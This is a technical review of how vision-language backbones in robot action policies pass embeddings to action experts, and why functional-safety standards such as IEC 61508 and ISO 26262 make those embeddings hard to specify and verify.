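# Specifying the latent outputs of a vision-language backbone in a robot policy

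## What does a vision-language backbone pass to the rest of a robot policy?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Its largest part is usually a vision-language model, already trained on web-scale images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them, which developers adapt to a robot. Collecting robot demonstrations takes hours of human teleoperation, and a model that already connects the word "mug" with the look of a mug does not have to learn that connection from them. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the approach to RT-2, the model that gave the class its name, and review 89 works published between December 2022 and October 2026.

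The vision-language model is the policy's backbone. A second, smaller network, called the action expert (or action head, when it is very small), turns the backbone's results into motor commands. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes MolmoAct2, an open policy led by the Allen Institute for AI, whose language model has 4.0 billion parameters and whose action expert has 621 million. The two are separate because language models produce one discrete token at a time, which works for text but is poorly suited to controlling motors. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, a policy that generates its actions as tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion. π0, a related policy with an action expert, runs at 10 hertz, compared with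 1.3 hertz for token-by-token policies.

The backbone passes arrays of numbers, called embeddings, to the action expert. The point where they enter the expert is called the interface.

### One control step

For example, MolmoAct2 might control a pair of tabletop arms with the instruction to put the red mug on the tray. Three cameras each supply an image, which the software scales to 384 by 384 pixels. A vision encoder divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch. A connector then combines the vectors from each 2-by-2 block of patches into one visual token, a vector of 2,560 numbers, which is the size the language model uses.

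For the prompt, the software only has to look up a learned vector of 2,560 numbers for each word or word fragment. Besides the instruction, the prompt includes the names of the robot and the control mode, and the current joint and gripper readings. Each reading is rounded to one of 256 levels, and each level has its own token. The vectors for the pictures, the words and the readings then form one sequence.

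That sequence passes through 36 transformer layers. In each, an operation called attention computes three things from every vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others and mixes in their values in proportion to the match, so the position of the word "mug" can take up information from the patches that show the mug. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations add their results to what is already there. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a study of the same model family, writes the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

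$$h^{\ell} = x + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell}(a^i + m^i)$$

Here x is the input vector, aⁱ and mⁱ are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network in layer i, and the vectors h are the hidden states. Every layer adds to the same 2,560 numbers, and the architecture doesn't reserve any coordinate for a particular property, such as position or colour.

The action expert starts with an array of random noise, 30 time steps by 32 motor dimensions (smaller robots leave some dimensions empty). It uses the embeddings to estimate the direction that would turn the array into a plausible motion, then moves the array a tenth of the full step in that direction. It does this ten times, a method called flow matching. The result is an action chunk, here one second of motion, which the software rescales into joint positions. The backbone runs once per chunk. For a shorter chunk of ten steps, Fang and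 colleagues report 55.79 actions per second on one H100 processor, which works out to about 0.18 seconds from image to chunk.

### Where the action side reads the backbone

Published policies tap the backbone in quite different places. The oldest arrangement has no separate expert. The language model goes on predicting tokens, and some of the tokens stand for motor values:

$$p(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o\,h_j^{L})$$

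where L is the last layer and W_o converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. RT-2 and OpenVLA work this way, with one token per bin of each motor dimension. FAST, a newer scheme, compresses the whole chunk before turning it into tokens. What leaves the backbone here does have a defined meaning, because a fixed rule converts each token sequence back into motor values. But it is the robot's command, and the backbone is then the entire policy. An assessor gets no separate statement of what the backbone took the scene to be.

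A small head can also read the final hidden states directly, a = g(h^L). According to *When to Switch* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT inserts placeholder positions into the sequence and regresses the whole action chunk from their features, without a denoising loop. *H-VLA* (2026) follows an earlier policy, CogACT, in appending one learned token to the sequence and passing on only that token's hidden state. It calls this vector the "cognition feature", though no one has defined what "cognition" means here.

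Other policies stop partway up. Rho, a family of two-armed policies from Microsoft Research, reads decoder block 14 of 32. Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rho*, pass each hidden state through one learned linear map:

$$c = W h^{14}, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{2048 \times 3072}$$

All 12 blocks of Rho's action expert read this same c. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is similar. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, it keeps 16 of its backbone's 28 text layers, and the loading software deletes the other 12. For a simulated tabletop task with two camera views, *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports that 151 to 155 vectors are passed to the action side, 128 of them for image tokens. These are layer-16 vectors for pieces of the images and prompt. NVIDIA calls them "high-level action tokens", although no table converts them into actions.

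The third form exposes the whole depth of the backbone. In MolmoAct2, block ℓ of the expert receives the keys and values that backbone layer ℓ computed for its own attention, after a learned projection of each:

$$\tilde K_\ell = P_K K_\ell, \qquad \tilde V_\ell = P_V V_\ell, \qquad A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_\ell \tilde K_\ell^{\top} / \sqrt{d_h}\big)$$

The queries Q come from the half-finished motion, and d_h is the width of one attention head. A holds the attention weights, which the block uses to compute a weighted sum of the projected values. The projections shrink each key and value from 1,024 numbers to 768. π0 introduced this layer-by-layer arrangement, and *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5, Wall-OSS-0.5 and MolmoAct2 among the policies that keep or adapt it. Kadam and Parsa call flow-matching experts the current default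 in frontier systems, so an assessor is more likely to encounter the second or third form than action tokens.

Researchers have no agreed principle for choosing where to read from the backbone. On LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, Fang and colleagues reached 95.9% average success with keys and values from every layer and 94.0% with hidden states. Bagaria and colleagues found roughly the opposite on RoboEval, a benchmark for two-armed robots, where success was 67.3% when every expert block read the same layer and 60.5% when successive blocks read different ones. The two tests differ in benchmark and in what the expert received from each layer, so the results don't strictly conflict. Both teams decided by comparing success rates. *LayerRoute* (2026) uses the current state of the half-finished motion to determine the mix of backbone layers that the action module reads, so the mix changes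 during operation.

### How many numbers cross

Rho's published configuration permits a count. The policy takes up to three camera views, each scaled to 256 by 256 pixels and cut into patches of 16 by 16. That makes 256 visual tokens per view and 768 in all. Each carries 2,048 numbers after the projection:

$$3 \times 256 \times 2{,}048 = 1{,}572{,}864$$

Each text token in the prompt adds another 2,048 numbers. MolmoAct2's interface is larger, with each token contributing a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of 36 layers, or 73,728 numbers before projection. Its image size and pooling imply between 169 and 196 visual tokens per camera, depending on how the software handles the leftover row of patches at the edge.

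In an older robot, the component corresponding to the vision-language backbone would be a conventional pose estimator, which outputs an object's position and orientation.

| Component | Camera views | Numbers handed over per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pose estimator | any | 6 per object |
| H-VLA (one token, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2) | 1 | 4,096 |
| Rho (one layer, projected) | 3 | about 1.6 million |
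| MolmoAct2 (keys and values, all layers) | 3 | 37 to 43 million |

Rho's expert therefore receives about 260,000 times as many numbers as a controller that needs the pose of one mug. It also receives more numbers than the cameras supplied, since three colour images of that size hold 589,824 values. Unlike a pose estimator, the backbone does not reduce the scene to a few numbers.

These counts overstate the information involved. The images and the prompt fully determine the embeddings, so the arrays that can occur fill only a small part of the space that 1.6 million numbers could span. The greater difference from the pose estimator is that the individual numbers in a visual token have no unit or frame of reference. The pose estimator's six numbers are distances and angles in a stated frame, so a person can check them by measurement.

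### Training across the interface

Could training have given these numbers a meaning anyway? Two losses do most of the work. The first scores next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_j M_j \log p(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})$$

where M marks the positions that count. The second trains the action expert. It takes a demonstrated chunk a, blends it with noise ε to get x_t = (1−t)ε + ta, and penalises the expert f for misjudging the direction from noise to motion:

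$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_t, t, c) - (a - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

Here c stands for the embeddings. Training works backwards from the loss and computes a correction (a gradient) for each weight it reaches. It reaches the expert's weights first, and developers disagree about whether it should continue across the interface into the backbone.

The simplest approach is to freeze the backbone and train only the new parts. NVIDIA publishes a workflow that adapts GR00T N1.7 with the language model frozen. Driess and colleagues found that freezing failed in their setting, with 0% performance on shirt folding. They attribute this to pretraining that included no robot data, which left the model's features inadequate for control. Freezing hurt performance much less in MolmoAct2, where training the expert alone gave 93.05% on LIBERO, against 96.95% for full fine-tuning with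 the other settings equal. A likely reason for the difference is that MolmoAct2's backbone had already been through 200,000 training steps, most of them on robot trajectories. Backbones described as frozen in current policies have often been adapted to robots beforehand.

Full fine-tuning lets the expert's corrections change the backbone's weights. Rho's developers first set the backbone's learning rate to one hundredth of the expert's, then use a single rate for all trainable parts when they adapt the policy to a particular task. Each such adaptation gives the backbone different weights from the version its developer released, so the same photograph generally produces different embeddings.

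Knowledge insulation is the compromise that Driess and colleagues proposed. A new expert starts with random weights, and its early corrections can damage what the backbone already knows. They show π0, told to put a spoon in the bin, picking up a piece of trash instead. Their remedy is a stop-gradient, written sg: an operation that passes numbers forward unchanged and blocks every correction coming back. The expert's attention output becomes

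$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

with b for backbone, a for action expert, and P for the attention weights, whose calculation treats the backbone's keys in the same way. The backbone meanwhile learns to predict the same motions as discrete tokens. Driess and colleagues regard this second ingredient as essential, since without it nothing would adapt the backbone to control.

The evidence for insulation is mixed. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on π0.5 and measured average success of 28.0% with insulation and 24.7% without it. When they left out training on subtasks, the figures were 26.0% and 17.3%. Fang and colleagues insulate MolmoAct2's backbone while they introduce the expert, then drop the insulation for the final fine-tuning, where it made no consistent difference. Hancock and colleagues ran the cleanest test, mainly on a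 driving policy, by varying insulation and action-token training independently. When they scored predicted trajectories against recorded ones, insulation hardly mattered as long as the backbone also learned action tokens; without the tokens, removing insulation cut the error by roughly 25%. In closed-loop simulation, where the policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, removing insulation raised route progress by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without them. Whether to use insulation seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

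### What the training objectives measure

The choice matters less for the meaning of an embedding than it might seem. In the flow loss, c appears only as an input to f. The loss compares two arrays of motor values, so any embeddings that let the expert produce the demonstrated motion will do. Insulation stops the flow loss from training the backbone and leaves the next-token loss, which scores the tokens output at the top of the network. In Rho, the expert reads the embeddings at block 14, so the remaining decoder blocks lie between those embeddings and the tokens that the loss scores.

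The best argument that the backbone's latent outputs have a definite meaning is that the backbone is trained on visual questions. About one in ten of Rho's pretraining updates trains it to point at objects or free space, or to answer questions about pictures. A pointing answer gives a location in the image, so a low loss on these examples shows that the backbone can produce the location when asked. It does not determine which of the 3,072 numbers at block 14 encode the location, or whether they encode it at all when the prompt is an instruction to move something.

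Some policies make readable predictions before producing a motion. The FineART policy outputs its next subtask as text. MolmoAct2-Think first predicts a 10-by-10 grid of depth codes, which an engineer could compare with a measured depth map. But its action expert uses keys and values from the depth codes, the images and the prompt together. In the version fine-tuned for LIBERO, a learned gate scales the depth part and initially lets through only about 2% of it. A correct depth grid therefore doesn't guarantee that the motion relied on it.

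Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating an objective for latent vectors. In two of the four training schemes they compare, the policy is trained to predict features of future camera frames, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from those features. The target features come from V-JEPA 2, a frozen video model, and are themselves embeddings whose coordinates have no stated meaning.

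## What must a reused component be specified to do before it can be checked?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, for example by stopping a motor when a person steps too close. Its standards let a team build a safety function partly from software that another company wrote for another purpose, provided the team specifies what the software must do in its new role and produces evidence that it does so. The training losses of a vision-language-action policy don't define what the backbone's embeddings must do, so someone would have to write that specification.

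### How a robot comes under the software standards

The general standard is IEC 61508, and its third part covers software. The current edition is IEC (2010). IEC (2026) still lists the third edition as in development after voting closed and the proof came back on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, from The 61508 Association, an industry group that writes guidance for developers and assessors, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The committee draft, IEC (2025), keeps the annex on safety manuals mandatory, so the requirements described here are likely to carry over. None of the ten technical changes that IEC lists for the new edition mentions machine learning.

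Machinery, including robots, has its own standard, IEC 62061, whose definitions IEC aligned with those of IEC 61508 in 2021. It suits an integrator who buys a certified safety controller and programs it in a restricted language. An integrator who uses a full programming language such as C or Ada must instead apply IEC 61508 in full and cannot use IEC 62061, according to The 61508 Association's handbook for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*. Neural-network policies run on software written in full programming languages. Carmakers have ISO 26262, which ISO (2011) describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It does not bind robot developers, but much of the work on specifying learned perception refers to it.

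These requirements apply to software that performs a safety function, so a developer may hope to exempt the policy by adding a separate safety device, but the safety function must actually be separate from the policy. When one piece of software handles both safety functions and ordinary ones, assessors treat all of it as safety-related unless the design shows that the two are independent. A VLA policy that must put the mug on the tray without hitting the operator's hand uses the same weights for both functions.

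### The provisions on reused software

IEC 61508-3 offers several routes for existing software. Route 1 covers software whose developer followed the standard from the start, which is not how vision-language models are developed. A proven-in-use argument relies on auditable records of field operation, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a similar exception in ISO 26262 that extends to off-the-shelf components. For a backbone whose weights change with each adaptation, the realistic option is Route 3, an assessment of software that was not developed to the standard.

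The assessors' checklist for Route 3 starts with a fully documented specification of what the software must do in its new application, as precise as for any other safety software. The integrator also needs a design specification, reviews and tests that cover all parts of the code, and a list of the credible ways the software can fail, with a countermeasure for each. Functions that the new system does not need must not interfere with it, so the integrator has to remove them, disable them, isolate them or test extensively for interference. A backbone's abilities to caption photographs and read receipts are stored in the same weights as its ability to find a mug, so an engineer cannot simply delete them.

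Whatever the route, the reused element needs a safety manual that tells an integrator how to use it safely. Annex D of IEC 61508-3 governs the manual's contents. According to the 61508 Association's guidance, these include the element's scope and version, the hardware and software it must run on, the assumptions behind its safe use, its fault handling and safe state, its outstanding issues, and the constraints the integrator must observe. Every claim in the manual needs a justification. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), the manual is more important than any certificate, and an element with a certificate but no manual does not comply.

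An integrator may create the evidence or supplement what the supplier provides, so a robot company could in principle write the missing manual for someone else's backbone. If no evidence exists, the element cannot go into a safety-related system.

ISO 26262 covers components whose suppliers do not know the final product. Such a component is called a safety element out of context, and typical examples are microcontrollers and communication software. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, explains the process. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, builds and verifies the element against them, and writes down the conditions that the surrounding system must meet. The integrator derives requirements from the hazards of the actual vehicle and compares them with the assumed ones. If they do not match,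 or if the vehicle cannot meet the conditions, the integrator must add safety measures or choose another element.

A backbone's developer is in much the same position, since nobody training a general vision-language model knows which robot will use it. But the developer has not published any assumed safety requirements for the embeddings, so the integrator has nothing to compare.

Clause 12 of ISO 26262 part 8 also covers the qualification of software components, and ZVEI counts the review of that qualification among the evidence for an assessment. Any safety requirement on the component must also satisfy clause 6 of the same part. In the 2011 edition, it has to be unambiguous and comprehensible, atomic (not divisible into two requirements at the same level), internally consistent, feasible and verifiable. ISO counts a requirement as comprehensible when a reader at the next level of the design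 understands its meaning. "Coordinate 1,007 of each visual token shall stay below 3" would be atomic and easy to verify, but it would not be comprehensible, because an engineer responsible for the robot's motions would not know what it was for.

In different terms, these provisions call for much the same six entries: the element's intended function; its interface, with units, value ranges and tolerances; the operating conditions under which the function holds; its behaviour when the input is abnormal; its known faults; and evidence that it conforms to the rest. Tests depend on the interface entry, because pass and fail criteria under IEC 61508-3 consist of required input signals and their values, expected output signals and their values, and tolerances. Testing therefore requires an oracle, meaning any way of deciding whether a given output is correct.

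### A learned component that has a specification

Committees wrote these standards with hand-coded software in mind, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows that the list can also be filled in for a neural network. The researchers built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car, and published a complete safety case for its pedestrian detector, which includes a neural network that draws boxes around people in camera images.

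The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements. SMIRK must identify pedestrians whenever the radar data imply a collision within four seconds (the "if"). It must also reject input that does not resemble the training data (the "only if"), since braking hard for a traffic cone can kill someone.

Within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and locate each one to within 50 centimetres. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The specification also limits the operating domain to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 kilometres per hour and at most one pedestrian, moving at less than 15 kilometres per hour.

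An engineer can check each of these figures because the simulation sets the pedestrian's position, so every test image has a correct label to compare with the detector's box.

A requirement can be verifiable without anyone having shown that it is strict enough. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a University of York method for assuring learned components, and then confirmed by testing that it worked for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. *The missing link* (2021) discusses the same 50-centimetre requirement in earlier work on pedestrian detection, and describes it as a compelling illustration that lacks a general method for deriving component requirements from system requirements. Specifying and checking a component this way is also a lot of work.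 The AMLAS process produces 34 items of safety evidence, in this case for one detector on a sunny road with one pedestrian.

SMIRK's detector, YOLOv5, also has a backbone, which extracts features from the image. A neck then combines these features at several scales, and a head outputs the boxes. The performance requirements don't cover the features, only the head's output, for which labels exist. The corresponding output in a robot policy comes from the action expert, and it is the motion of the whole robot. SMIRK is therefore a good precedent for specifying an entire policy, but a much weaker one for specifying the backbone that developers reuse.

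The table compares the detector with a conventional distance sensor and with a vision-language backbone considered at the interface. The sensor's entries follow the 61508 Association's checklist for safety manuals.

| Entry | Distance sensor | Person detector (SMIRK) | Vision-language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Measure the distance to the nearest object within a stated time | Identify pedestrians on or near the road when a collision is less than 4 s away | Empty: no statement of what the embeddings must convey |
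| Interface and value ranges | A distance in metres, with stated range and tolerance | Pedestrian positions within 50 cm, up to 80 m away, at 10 images per second | Array shape and number format; no units, valid range or tolerance |
| Operating conditions | Environmental, electromagnetic and mechanical limits | Clear day, rural road, up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian | Image size and prompt format; no stated range of scenes |
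| Behaviour under abnormal input | A defined output state that makes the machine safe | An anomaly detector rejects unfamiliar images | Empty: an unfamiliar image still yields an array of the usual shape |
| Known faults | Failure modes, each with an estimated rate | Log of erroneous behaviour; no claim for people sitting or lying down | Empty for the embeddings; model cards list limits of the released model |
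| Evidence of conformity | Failure analysis, and tests against a measured distance | Tests on labelled images, within a full safety case | Benchmark scores for text answers and for whole policies |

Even the sensor's column is less exact than it looks. The 61508 Association warns that engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within an order of magnitude. An assessor can still work with such an estimate when the failure is defined.

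### Specifying only part of the function

SMIRK's numbers do not define what a pedestrian looks like. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) says that listing the correct outputs for every possible input is infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. It instead requires the outputs to meet certain guarantees whenever the inputs satisfy stated assumptions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that some perception functions may be impossible to specify completely, even in principle, and proposes that the standard require a partial specification instead of a complete one.

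*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) works out what a partial specification could contain. For a classifier f that outputs 1 when image x shows a pedestrian, three kinds of statement are

$$f(x)=1 \Rightarrow N(x), \qquad S(x) \Rightarrow f(x)=1, \qquad f(\mathrm{addSnow}(x)) = f(x)$$

N is a necessary condition, such as the figure being less than 8 feet tall, and S is a sufficient condition. The last statement is an invariant, which says that adding snow to the picture must not change the answer. Engineers can use all three to generate extra training and test images. They can also program the necessary and sufficient conditions directly as a gate, so that the neural network is used only for cases the conditions don't settle.

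With a partial specification, tests against requirements can check only the behaviour it covers. The rest depends on the data set, which *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes as an implicit specification of a perception component. Even where a test exists, a component can pass it for the wrong reason, so *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds a requirement to analyse why each test passed or failed. Learned components also usually get some test cases wrong, but ISO 26262 treats every software failure on a known input as serious, although it tolerates a small rate of random failure in hardware.

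If nobody can write down what a car looks like, people can at least show when they still recognise one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn this into requirements that a program can check. They first measure how much an alteration such as frost or blur degrades an image:

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

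VIF is an existing image-quality score that equals 1 for a perfect copy. Experiments with about 2,000 participants then gave the largest change, t, that leaves human recognition of cars unaffected, for each of eight alterations. The correctness requirement is that the component should do no worse on images altered within that range than on the originals:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

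Here m is a performance measure such as accuracy, f is the component, f* gives the true labels, P_X is the set of original images, and P_{T,t} is the set altered by T up to the limit t. The limit for frost is 0.84, or 0.91 for a companion requirement that the component's prediction stay the same whether or not it was right. Hu and colleagues checked 13 pretrained image classifiers this way and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

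This approach is hard to apply to a backbone, even though it treats the component as a black box. The correctness requirement needs f*, and nobody can supply true labels for an embedding. The companion requirement doesn't use labels, but it needs a way to decide whether two outputs are the same. That is trivial for a label such as "car", but the embeddings of a clear mug and a frosted one will almost always differ somewhat. Setting a tolerance would require knowing how much difference the action expert can tolerate. Human recognition may also be too lenient a standard for a robot arm, since a person can recognise a frosted mug without knowing to the millimetre where its handle is.

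### One missing entry empties the others

Most of the empty cells in the backbone's column are empty because the first one, the intended function, is. A fault is a departure from the intended function, evidence of conformity compares outputs with that function, and an operating domain is the set of conditions under which the function holds. Until someone states what the embeddings must convey, an engineer cannot fill in the remaining cells, however many tests the team runs.

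*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck" in learned systems that control physical equipment. It proposes using large pretrained models to draft candidate requirements from regulations, incident reports and operating procedures, then validating those requirements through consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This could well make specifying a robot faster. But those documents are about people, objects and machines, so they are unlikely to provide a basis for a requirement on the hidden states at block 14.

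### Model cards as specifications

A backbone's model card, a short document that the developer publishes with the weights, is usually the closest thing it has to a safety manual. *A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a catalogue of model capabilities from these cards. The cards typically give intended uses, performance and known limitations, which nominally address three of the six entries. If a listed limitation covers the planned job, an integrator can reject the backbone without testing it.

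A model card may not be enough to justify accepting a backbone. Jin and colleagues find current documentation often too coarse for a particular task. In their example, a card reports strong performance on question answering but omits how the model handles medical jargon. For the robot with the mug, an overall score on visual questions would not specify how far off the mug's position may be, at what distance and in what light. SMIRK's specification gives those figures for pedestrians.

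Even a more precise card would describe the wrong output, because its scores are based on the released model's text answers, while the action expert usually uses a different output. GR00T N1.7 is the clearest case. Its backbone has had its upper layers deleted, so it cannot produce text answers as the original model did, and the card's scores measure an ability it no longer has.

The weights may also differ. Even when reused software has an IEC 61508 certificate, assessors must check that the certified version is the one going into the product. Jin and colleagues warn that each update to a pretrained model may change a system's behaviour in unforeseen ways, and *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls for standards under which developers re-certify such models as they evolve. A robot company that wrote its own safety manual for Rho's backbone would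 have to reassess its evidence each time it adapted the policy to a new task.

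## Why can requirements not simply be written on the embeddings?

Two robots can move identically in every situation while one satisfies a requirement written on the embeddings and the other violates it. This can happen even with a rule such as "the first coordinate shall exceed 0.3 when the mug is within reach", which looks as easy to check as a limit on a voltage because the embeddings are numbers that a program can read.

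### The same robot in different coordinates

Let B be the backbone and H the head, meaning whatever turns the embeddings into motion. For an input x, the robot's motion is H(B(x)). Now choose any invertible matrix A, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes. Multiply the embeddings by A as they leave the backbone, and let the head multiply by A⁻¹ before it does anything else:

$$(HA^{-1})\big(AB(x)\big) = H\big(B(x)\big)$$

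The matrices cancel for every input, so the new pair of networks produces the same motions from different embeddings.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, z = (0.2, 0.4), and the head sets the arm's speed to half the first one. Its weights are w = (0.5, 0) and the speed is 0.1 metres per second. Then apply a change of coordinates:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Az = (0.6,\ 0.4), \qquad wA^{-1} = (0.5,\ -0.5)$$

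The speed is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, which is still 0.1. The original system fails the rule "first coordinate above 0.3", and the new one passes it. An assessor who relied on this rule would reject the first robot and accept the second, although the two move identically.

This matters even if nobody inserts a matrix on purpose. Rho has a learned linear map W between its backbone and its action expert. If the expert's first operation on W's output is also linear, training could equally well have produced AW, for some invertible matrix A, with the expert's weights adjusted to match. The flow loss compares only motions, so it has the same value for both.

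Some requirements keep their meaning when the coordinates change. A speed limit of 0.25 is written as 0.5z₁ ≤ 0.25 in the original coordinates and 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ ≤ 0.25 in the new ones. But this only limits the speed, which the engineer could have checked at the motors.

### What normalisation rules out

Inside a transformer, not every A is possible. Normalisation steps between the layers rescale each vector, and in the common version, RMSNorm, they divide it by a measure of its length. The matrix A above stretches some vectors more than others, so it would not pass through this step unchanged. A rotation would, because it preserves length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection),

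$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^{\top} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)$$

where each row of X is one hidden state. An engineer can therefore build Q into every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states, and its inverse into every matrix that reads them, without changing the network's output. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to compress models. They rotate the hidden states so that the least important directions end up in the last coordinates, then delete those. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been trained for. A supplier who compressed a backbone this way would change every coordinate that a customer's requirement might mention.

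RMSNorm usually also has a learned gain for each coordinate, which Ashkboos and colleagues absorb into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are left in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections still permitted are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also permits reordering, but the signs can be flipped only all together. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, including an image model, and their outputs changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by 105.8.

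The rule in the example fails even under this restricted freedom. Swapping the two coordinates gives an embedding of (0.4, 0.2) and head weights of (0, 0.5). The speed is still 0.1, but the first coordinate is now above 0.3.

How often coordinates move depends on whether the models share a pretrained base. In Sweeney's comparisons of published language models, versions fine-tuned from the same base mostly kept their coordinates in place, with retention of 96.2% to 100%. Between separately pretrained models, no reordering of the whole space held up on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart. So a coordinate rule could plausibly still work after a policy is adapted to a new task, but probably not after a switch to the next generation of backbone.

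There is also evidence that coordinates are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they first rotated one model's coordinates at random. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so it is real, but it is far too small to give any one coordinate a dependable meaning.

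### A rule for one frozen model

An engineer can still freeze one version of one backbone and write a rule for it. The limit of 3 on coordinate 1,007 is then well defined.

A limit on arm speed is based on the injury that a faster arm could cause. A limit of 3 on an embedding coordinate has no such basis, unless someone derives it by working backwards from the motion through the action expert. An engineer might notice that the coordinate was above 3 in most failed grasps, but this is a correlation in one set of trials and might not hold in another kitchen.

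The rule also lacks an independent source of correct values to test against. An engineer can check a pose estimate with a tape measure, but if the backbone outputs 2.7 for coordinate 1,007, the correct value can only come from the backbone itself.

### Features that share coordinates

A requirement on one quantity, such as the state of the gripper, is unlikely to be expressible on a single coordinate of the embedding. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes each coordinate of a policy's hidden states as mixing parts of many quantities, with a single quantity such as the gripper action spread over several coordinates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions.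 The networks keep only the two most important features when the features often occur together, but can store more when the features are rare, with some interference between them.

Interference would cause problems even for a rule about a direction instead of a coordinate. Suppose two coordinates store three facts along directions 120 degrees apart, and the first fact, "mug present", points along (1, 0). With only a mug in view, the reading along that direction is 1. If the second fact also becomes true, its vector (−0.5, 0.87) is added, and the reading for the mug drops to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would then miss the mug. The threshold is valid only for certain combinations of facts, which a specification would have to list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the relevant theory, which mainly provides conditions on how wide a layer must be for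 a given decoder to read the features back.

### How much do different models agree?

Embeddings can differ between equivalent systems, but several lines of research suggest that they differ less than they could. If so, requirements could be written on the features that the embeddings share.

The most precise result is a theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers models that compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token, from an embedding f(x) and a learned vector g(y):

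$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

If two such models always give the same probabilities, they also give the same ratio of probabilities for any two outputs. Taking logarithms cancels the denominators:

$$\big(g_1(y_a)-g_1(y_b)\big)^{\top} f_1(x) = \big(g_2(y_a)-g_2(y_b)\big)^{\top} f_2(x)$$

For an embedding of length M, take M different pairs of outputs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂. If both matrices are invertible, then

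$$f_1(x) = (L_2L_1^{-1})^{\top} f_2(x)$$

so the two embeddings are the same up to one fixed matrix. Any requirement that such a matrix doesn't affect would hold for both models or for neither. "Some linear readout recovers the mug's position to within a centimetre" is an example, and probes test statements of this kind.

The theorem applies to the last hidden state before the probabilities. It therefore fits policies that output actions as tokens, like OpenVLA, but not Rho or GR00T N1.7, whose experts take their input from an intermediate layer of the backbone. The theorem also requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. The toy head receives two coordinates but computes its one speed from only the first, so the second could contain anything.

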